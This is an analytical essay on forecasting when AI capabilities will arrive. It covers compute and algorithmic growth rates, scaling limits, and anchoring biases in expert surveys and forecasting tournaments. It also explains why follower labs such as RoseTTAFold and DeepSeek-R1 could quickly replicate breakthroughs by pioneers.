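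Nobody can check an estimate of how much computing power a capability requires until AI reaches that capability, so a compute forecast can get every growth rate right and still miss by years. Faster growth has made this problem smaller. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about three years.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The rate that Cotra underestimated is still the hardest to measure. Developers can count chips, but researchers have to infer the effect of better ideas from what models achieve with a given amount of compute.

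The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and started with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error $L$ falls as it gets bigger and trains on more data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the amount of training data. $E$ is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of $N$ and $D$ grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more data. The growth rates that best fit the evaluations give the rate of algorithmic progress.

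They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow between 6.5-fold and 19-fold a year across that interval. In the example that started in 2020, the target date would range from 2029 to 2034.

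The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. If it does, leading developers gain from better methods (frontier algorithmic progress) at the same rate as the compute needed to match an old result falls (catch-up algorithmic progress). But some methods help large models much more than small ones, which makes the two rates differ.

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out much of what developers now do after the first stage of training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon instead. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share nearly the same algorithms, so any difference in horizon should come from compute. Models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as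 long.

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which by that relationship takes about 14 times as much effective compute. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. This is close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but the 95 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold. Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about applying a relationship from two model families to all the others.

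That caution seems right. If we put METR's more recent doubling time of 105 days into the same calculation, effective compute would have to grow about 200-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 50-fold. Algorithms may have improved that much on software tasks, but it's more likely that reasoning models changed how long a time horizon developers get from each unit of compute, and that the old relationship no longer holds. Either way, a rate estimated from models up to 2023 is a poor guide to the current rate.

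### Where growth in compute could stop

Compute forecasts are most useful if the inputs stop growing at their past rate. The most likely limits are electricity, chips, data and money.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how large a single training run could get by 2030. Available power would limit a run to around 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Chip supply and training data would each limit it to around 10<sup>30</sup>, and delays in moving data between chips would limit it to around 10<sup>31</sup>. Training GPT-4 took a few times 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the largest runs grew fourfold each year, they would reach the power limit around 2029.

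Chip supply was still growing very fast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter. That was 65 percent more than in the second quarter, and because the chips were also more powerful, their total computing power doubled. These figures cover only one supplier's best quarter, so they don't establish a trend, but they don't suggest a shortage.

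The financial limit is much less certain. Epoch AI's 2023 model assumed that the most anyone would spend on one training run was between 0.014 and 1.46 percent of world output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. If spending doubled every year, it would take almost seven years to rise from the bottom of that range to the top. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so the low end already looks affordable, although the company also has many other expenses.

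Training runs can't keep getting longer either. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length, a run would achieve more effective compute by the same deadline if it started later. If hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor $r$ each year, the best length for a run is $1/\ln r$ years. With chips improving 1.32-fold a year and algorithms threefold, that is just under nine months. Epoch AI uses this kind of reasoning to estimate when training time will stop growing. Longer runs contributed to the 3.6-fold growth in training compute, so growth will slow somewhat when runs reach that length, even if spending keeps growing at the same rate.

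### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

How much slower compute growth would slow AI progress depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. If training compute grew 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, its growth rate would be halved on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 5.7-fold a year, and progress would continue at 73 percent of its old pace on the same scale.

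Whitfill and colleagues think the loss would be larger, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. They assume that algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the compute available for experiments, $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That rate can stay constant only if $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $E$. If growth in compute halves, growth in algorithmic efficiency soon halves too, and so does growth in the time horizon.

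To estimate the effect on dates, they used OpenAI's spending projections, in which its compute stays near the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under these projections, an AI with a 50 percent time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

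The evidence for the model is decent but limited. Within the two model families, one straight line relating the logarithms of compute and horizon explains 91 percent of the variation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training data raises this to 95 percent. But the relationship bends slightly at the top, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that bend, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

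The paper's strongest assumption is that experiments, not researchers, hold back progress. The result hardly changes if human researchers matter too, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The paper also assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute, and says the forecast holds only until something like that begins.

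METR found that Anthropic's recent speed-up came mostly from AI itself, not from faster growth in training compute. That couldn't have happened if horizons grew strictly in proportion to compute, as assumed here, so the long delays are less likely. The finding doesn't show that compute no longer matters, since the AI doing the research runs on it.

A slowdown would also cause a shorter delay on the faster recent trend, because less of the growth would remain when it began. Suppose horizons start at 16 hours in May 2026 and their growth rate halves at the beginning of 2028. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, the slowdown would delay reaching 2,000 hours by almost two and a half years. If they had been doubling every 105 days, most of the necessary doublings would have happened before 2028, and the delay would be about four months.

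### Anthropic's delay

A developer can also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, so that the company can improve security and alignment. Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by then.

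Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates it.

The two claims are compatible. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival without much changing when the technology arrives. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run that starts six weeks late uses methods about 14 percent more efficient. The company loses some weeks of work with the new model, but it keeps most of what will make the following model better.

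Restricting how a company uses its models appears to do more. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to the 14-day wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. With the longer wait, the estimated delay is about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

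In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) looked further ahead, to superintelligence, and estimated delays of 37 days for the short wait and 126 days for the 60-day one. The total delay exceeds a single waiting period because the wait applies to one model after another. It is still only a few months because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates aren't independent of Lifland's, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Gould and Bostock's estimates would be too low if each new model helped research much more than the one before it.

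## Have experts anchored too heavily on past progress?

The growth rates in a compute model are explicit, so critics like Crox can replace them when better data arrive, but an expert who names only a year gives them no assumptions to revise. The expert's estimate may come partly from knowledge of the field and partly from anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting figure. In AI forecasting, critics mostly worry about anchoring on the past rate of progress.

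In the classic anchoring experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among those who had seen 65.

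A year later, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that people are also bad at extrapolating exponential growth by intuition from numbers and graphs. In many cases, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

These biases lead to different mistakes in AI forecasting. Forecasters who anchor on the past rate of progress will be right if that rate continues and too cautious if it rises, while those who anchor on AI's present level will be too cautious even if the rate never changes. Relying less on trends would help forecasters anchored on the rate but hurt those anchored on the level.

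### Hanson's question

Hanson's 2012 method bases its forecast entirely on the past rate of progress. He asked experts how far their own subfield had come in 20 years, then extended that rate. An advantage of this method is that experts only have to describe what they have seen. The AI researchers Hanson knew typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, which implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance.

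What "5 percent" means depends on how the expert counts. Suppose AI starts with an ability of 1, human level is 64, and ability doubles every ten years. After 20 years it is at 4. On a linear scale, the field has covered

$$\frac{4-1}{64-1} \approx 5\%$$

of the distance, and Hanson's method gives another 400 years. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, it has covered

$$\frac{\log_2 4}{\log_2 64} = \frac{2}{6} \approx 33\%$$

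and the method gives another 40 years. Forty is correct here, because the doublings come at a steady pace. Two experts who agree on every fact could therefore give forecasts that differ tenfold.

Nobody knows which scale Hanson's experts had in mind. But 44 percent of them said that progress was accelerating, as did 67 percent of those asked a similar question in a larger 2016 survey. That belief is inconsistent with expecting progress to follow a straight line. The answers also depended heavily on who gave them. AI Impacts calculated that the answers from Hanson's sample implied 372 years and those from the 2016 sample only 36, but that the answers from 2016 respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield implied 142.

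Another problem with the 372-year figure is that it assumes computing power for AI will keep growing as it did in the 20 years that Hanson asked about, when it rose roughly a thousandfold. Physical limits would stop that growth long before 372 years had passed. If the world economy and computing power per dollar kept growing at their past rates for that long, the largest affordable training run would become about 10<sup>53</sup> times bigger. Starting from GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> operations, that gives 10<sup>76</sup>, which is 10<sup>31</sup> times the most that Erdil thinks evolution can have used to find the brain's learning algorithm.

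One could reply that AI lacks ideas that no amount of computing power will supply. That may be true, but Hanson can't easily make this reply, because he has suggested that better algorithms mostly follow from better hardware.

The logarithmic scale isn't necessarily right either. Its estimate of 40 years holds only if the doublings continue at the same speed, and developers can't keep increasing their spending at the past rate for that long.

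### Starting from what the task requires

Erdil, who reasons from how difficult a task is, gives several examples of forecasts that went wrong because they started from what AI could already do. In a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well wherever a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that work without hand-written rules. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a "prediction machine", shortly before it began to write and draw.

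Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20 percent) by the share of that work worth automating (23 percent) and by a cost saving of about 15 percent. He concluded that AI would add 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a somewhat better language model, but it leaves out every task that AI couldn't yet do at all.

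For those tasks, the human brain gives an idea of how much computing power and data, and how complex a learning algorithm, would be enough. By Erdil's estimates, the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 30 years. It learns from one lifetime's data, with a learning algorithm that takes up much less than 100 megabytes. In March 2025 Erdil judged that, for most tasks, AI developers could already match the brain's computing power and data, but not its algorithm. AI should therefore catch up first on tasks where people's own algorithms are least refined, so it should match people at scientific reasoning before it matches them at seeing and moving. By contrast, an influential economic study had treated the need for scientific skill as a reason to expect that a task would be hard for language models.

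That order has held up well. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in September 2026 (RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*), while METR had found that AI models had very short time horizons when operating a computer by looking at the screen.

The method gives much less information about dates. Erdil put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 significantly above 10 percent but couldn't say how far above, and Epoch AI notes that he has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. So someone can reject the past rate of progress as a guide without expecting human-level AI soon.

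### Surveys of AI researchers

In the best-known surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ask people who have published at leading AI conferences when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Machine intelligence is high-level when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year of survey | Sample | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
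| 2016 | 259 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 | 24 |

The sample sizes come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). It gives the 2022 median as 2050, which is probably an error, since it also reports a 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023, as do Sarma and colleagues. AI Impacts reports that the whole 2023 survey covered 2,778 authors.

The median date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. This looks more like experts reacting late to a surprise than steadily extrapolating past progress, though the 2023 survey also drew respondents from more conferences. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

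Other surveys don't fit a steady drift either. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was 2040 to 2050, earlier than Grace's respondents gave in 2016. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave 2060 for almost all human tasks.

The 2016 results show some sign of anchoring. When asked for a date, respondents gave a median of 45 years. Extrapolating from their answers about past progress by Hanson's method gives 36 years, which is fairly close. Their dates may reflect their sense of how fast the field had been moving, but they would have given the same answers if they had judged both the past pace and the date correctly.

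The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which they called full automation of labor. The median answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 2023 date was 69 years later than the date for every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra time economic deployment takes, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be about the same.

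The occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about which job machines would take over last, so respondents may have anchored on the hardest job they could think of. Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing the question can shift the median by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

The series has no newer published round that Sarma and colleagues could cite in early 2026. Grace had written in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

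Nobody can check the predicted dates for human-level AI yet, but the surveys also asked about smaller milestones. Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence reports that the 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated, though they expected faster progress in robots and game-playing systems and slower progress in language systems than actually occurred. The 2022 respondents did worse. They expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

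### Grading the tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, participants predict numbers that organisers can check within a few years. Participants often include superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments on politics and world events.

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked superforecasters to predict AI's best scores in June 2022. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44 percent to 57, and the best model reached 68. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, the best score at the time was about 7 percent. They expected 13 percent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50. Steinhardt himself had expected an even lower score on MATH than the forecasters did.

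The superforecasters can hardly have anchored on the past rate for MATH, because the test was only a few months old. They had a low starting score and a warning from the test's creators that bigger models were improving on it very slowly and that substantial progress would take new algorithms. Steinhardt learned quickly from the surprise. The actual MATH score for July 2023 was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, slightly below the median.

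Superforecasters took longer to adjust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
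| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Over all 38 questions, the individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend formula. This weakens the case that experts rely too heavily on the past, since on average they would have done better by relying on it completely. However, the formulas had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

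Participants in the same tournament predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Cotra expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on Cotra's post noticed that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. Here the experts seem to have deferred to people who had better forecasting records but knew less about AI.

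### A good year for benchmark forecasts

By 2025 forecasters were predicting benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where AI would stand at the end of it, and Epoch AI graded the answers. The median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and OSWorld, a test of using a computer, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

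These weren't typical experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

Even they greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suspects they anchored somewhat on the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The right figure for December was about $6.4 billion.

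To estimate how much this mattered, we can apply the 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion to $16 billion to a starting point of $6.4 billion instead. That gives almost $22 billion, which closes about half the gap on a logarithmic scale. The other half remains because actual growth was 4.8-fold in a year, faster than forecasters expected. Many had written that they were extending past growth of two- to threefold a year, so anchoring on the past rate may explain that half.

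### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow how experts' views change. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts in that round came from a wide range of fields and included 63 computer scientists, as well as economists, people from industry and researchers at policy think tanks.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the problems in the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, years ahead of the forecast. But one commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, about three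 more than the 2026 forecast implied.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons is more revealing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. With 255 days to go, METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 213 days, gives

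$$1.5 \times 2^{255/213} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

Extrapolating with the recent doubling time of 105 days gives about 8 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview. The institute gives the model's 80 percent horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, while Naam gives it as 4 hours. The match with the old rate could be a coincidence, but anchoring on an outdated rate would produce the same result.

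The same experts gave an even chance of an 8-hour horizon only by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, so the two medians together imply about three years per doubling after 2026, which is slower than any of METR's trends. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown, or many of them answered the long-range question without calculating. Superforecasters, who had been more cautious about AI than the experts in 2022, said 2028.

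The panel's median AGI date of 2050 also needs careful reading, because it applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Once the other 20 percent is included, the overall chance doesn't reach 50 percent until roughly 2057. Here AGI means a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

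Progress in mathematics surprised the panel more. In the second round, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025)). Spread evenly over the period, that is about 6 percent for the first year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came about a year after the survey, and on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem (Inc. Russia). These early results don't prove the 60 percent forecast wrong, but they suggest that the experts expected a solution in a later decade.

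Forecasters also misjudged how soon AI would rival them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the forecaster Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In February 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views on the question. By July, AI systems had matched superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis, and in September one won the Metaculus Cup (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

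### How much would AI speed up research?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi. Greenblatt follows the field closely and had good reasons for a low number.

Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the start of April, when Greenblatt wrote it. AI tools were then helping engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times as fast would have. But engineering is only part of research work, and researchers also need computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data. Allowing for this, Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made overall AI progress 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

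METR's roughly twofold estimate for Anthropic is much higher, but it includes causes other than AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which leaves a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. METR's range is wide, however, and at its lower end of 1.3, the speed-up from AI alone would be 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's forecast. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks at Anthropic, where Greenblatt already expected the largest effect.

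If Greenblatt's estimate was too low, the reason wasn't that it extended an old trend. The estimate multiplies several causes, so modest errors in each could compound into a large one. The forecast for the year also started at the level Greenblatt thought AI had already reached in April, which left little room for growth.

Greenblatt has since moved to earlier dates. Redwood Research now puts the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her 14 January forecasts for AI's software-engineering ability in 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

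### Misses in both directions

The table lists the clearest forecasting errors and the most likely reason for each. These reasons are judgements, since few forecasters wrote down how they reached their numbers.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Likeliest cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Too low** | | | | |
| MATH, June 2022 | 13% | 50% | Anchoring on a low score, with no trend to use | Planned Obsolescence |
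| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Ignoring the trend; expecting companies to hide high scores | Epoch AI |
| AI companies' yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | Outdated starting figure and past growth rate | Epoch AI |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Anchoring on the old doubling time | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI's effect on the pace of progress, 2026 | 1.15–1.3× | About 1.7× at Anthropic | Causal estimate too low; different measures | Zvi, Infobae |
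| **Too high** | | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Expecting scores to climb quickly to the ceiling | Epoch AI |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Round guesses by people absorbed in AI | Epoch AI |
| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 (experts) | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg | Expecting faster progress than before | Forecasting Research Institute |
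| CO<sub>2</sub> captured from the air, 2024 (experts) | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt | Expecting faster progress than before | Forecasting Research Institute |

The hydrogen forecast is listed as too high because the experts expected too much progress, and so too low a cost.

Anchoring on the past rate explains the time-horizon forecast well and the revenue forecast in part. It doesn't explain the Cybench forecast, where Epoch AI found that some forecasters hadn't extended the trend and had instead reasoned that the test was hard. Extending the trend in a straight line would have been more accurate. In the climate forecasts, the experts did the opposite of anchoring and predicted rapid growth in technologies that had barely started to grow.

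Forecast errors also seem to depend on the kind of outcome. A benchmark score can rise as soon as someone trains a better model, while a hydrogen industry needs investors, building sites and customers. Public concern about AI also changed more slowly than forecasters expected. According to Naam, so did AI's performance on real research work. *AI 2027* forecast somewhat faster progress than occurred. Revenue is the big exception, because it depends on customers but grew faster than even very optimistic forecasters predicted.

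Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI in 2022, perhaps because they tend to start from how often similar things have happened before. That works well for wars and elections but badly when a test score rises from 7 to 50 percent in about a year and a half.

When probabilities are small, the format of a question can affect answers more than any of these causes. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when they had to give a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds in the form "1 in X". Anchoring on past progress can't explain this 750,000-fold difference between formats.

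Accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

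## Why can later AI developers move faster than the pioneers?

Many of the results behind AI's trend lines come from developers who were following others. A follower gets from the pioneer proof that the goal is reachable, published methods and open weights (a model's trained parameters, free to download), experienced staff, and a stronger model whose answers it can train on. It also gets cheaper chips and better tools, but it would have those without the pioneer.

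### What anyone gains by starting late

At the rates used earlier for compute forecasts, each year chips deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar and algorithms become three times as efficient. A developer that starts two years after the pioneer can therefore reach the same level for about a fifteenth of the cost. Better chips alone would cut the cost only 1.7-fold, a fifth of the saving on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from better algorithms, which a follower has to learn from others or find for itself.

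The supply of chips has also grown rapidly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch their factories to AI chips. This growth isn't entirely separate from the follower effect, since the pioneers' success gave manufacturers a reason to switch.

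Elon Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, took full advantage of that supply, building two huge data centres, Colossus 1 and 2, in record time. It became one of only five companies able to spend billions of dollars on a leading model. But in spring 2026 Second Thoughts called xAI an unimportant player that kept losing key staff and was handing Colossus 1 to Anthropic because it couldn't use the data centre itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. xAI's computing power has grown very quickly, but that growth mostly reflects how fast Musk can build data centres.

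### AlphaFold 2

Epoch AI borrows the phrase "four minute mile" to describe how one lab's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too. A good example comes from biology. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's DeepMind, predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any rival at CASP14, a biennial contest. DeepMind gave a talk about it but did not publish its method. By June 2021, within seven months, a mostly academic team led from the University of Washington had posted a paper on its own version, RoseTTAFold. GeekWire quotes David Baker, whose laboratory led the work, as saying, "Our work is really based on their advances."

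The team knew that the problem was solvable and also had hints about how to solve it. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five design ideas from DeepMind's talk, including training the whole system at once, from the protein's sequence to its final three-dimensional shape. The team tried many combinations of the five, then added its own idea, a third part of the network that works on the three-dimensional shape while the other two are still processing the sequence and the distances within the protein. The team also had a head start because its lab had come second in the contest, and a weaker group with the same hints might have needed years.

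RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train, roughly half as many as AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may partly explain RoseTTAFold's lower score.

After DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and weights, another group matched the model's accuracy. According to *OpenProteinSet*, the group's reproduction, OpenFold, scored 73.8 on a newer set of proteins, while AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Training everything from scratch would have cost too much, so the group used AlphaFold 2's weights to generate some of the training data. A strong team had come close after only a talk, but a group matched AlphaFold 2 only with the full method and some of the model's output.

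### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and hid its chains of reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, reports that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school pupils, compared with 79.2 percent for o1.

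Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Its figure for o1, 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. R1 may therefore have needed a tenth of o1's compute, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

The core of DeepSeek's method is short enough to copy from a page. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong (there is a second reward for correct formatting). Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

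$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, all the scores equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training a first version, R1-Zero, by this method alone raised its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

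It's hard to say how much of this DeepSeek owed to OpenAI. Answers written by OpenAI's models had spread across the web and ended up in the training text for DeepSeek's base model, though DeepSeek denies adding any deliberately. To check that the method works without those answers, DeepSeek tried it on a small mathematics model from August 2024, a month before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for a version with ordinary training.

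Some followers had also started before the pioneer announced anything. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer when answering. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that's true, Anthropic had probably done much of the work already, and OpenAI shouldn't get all the credit for its speed.

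### Recipes and people

DeepSeek then became a pioneer for others. Alibaba followed R1's published recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, and Xiaomi followed it for MiMo, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek's paper also explains two approaches that didn't work: rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers. Learning about such failures can save a follower almost as much compute as learning what works.

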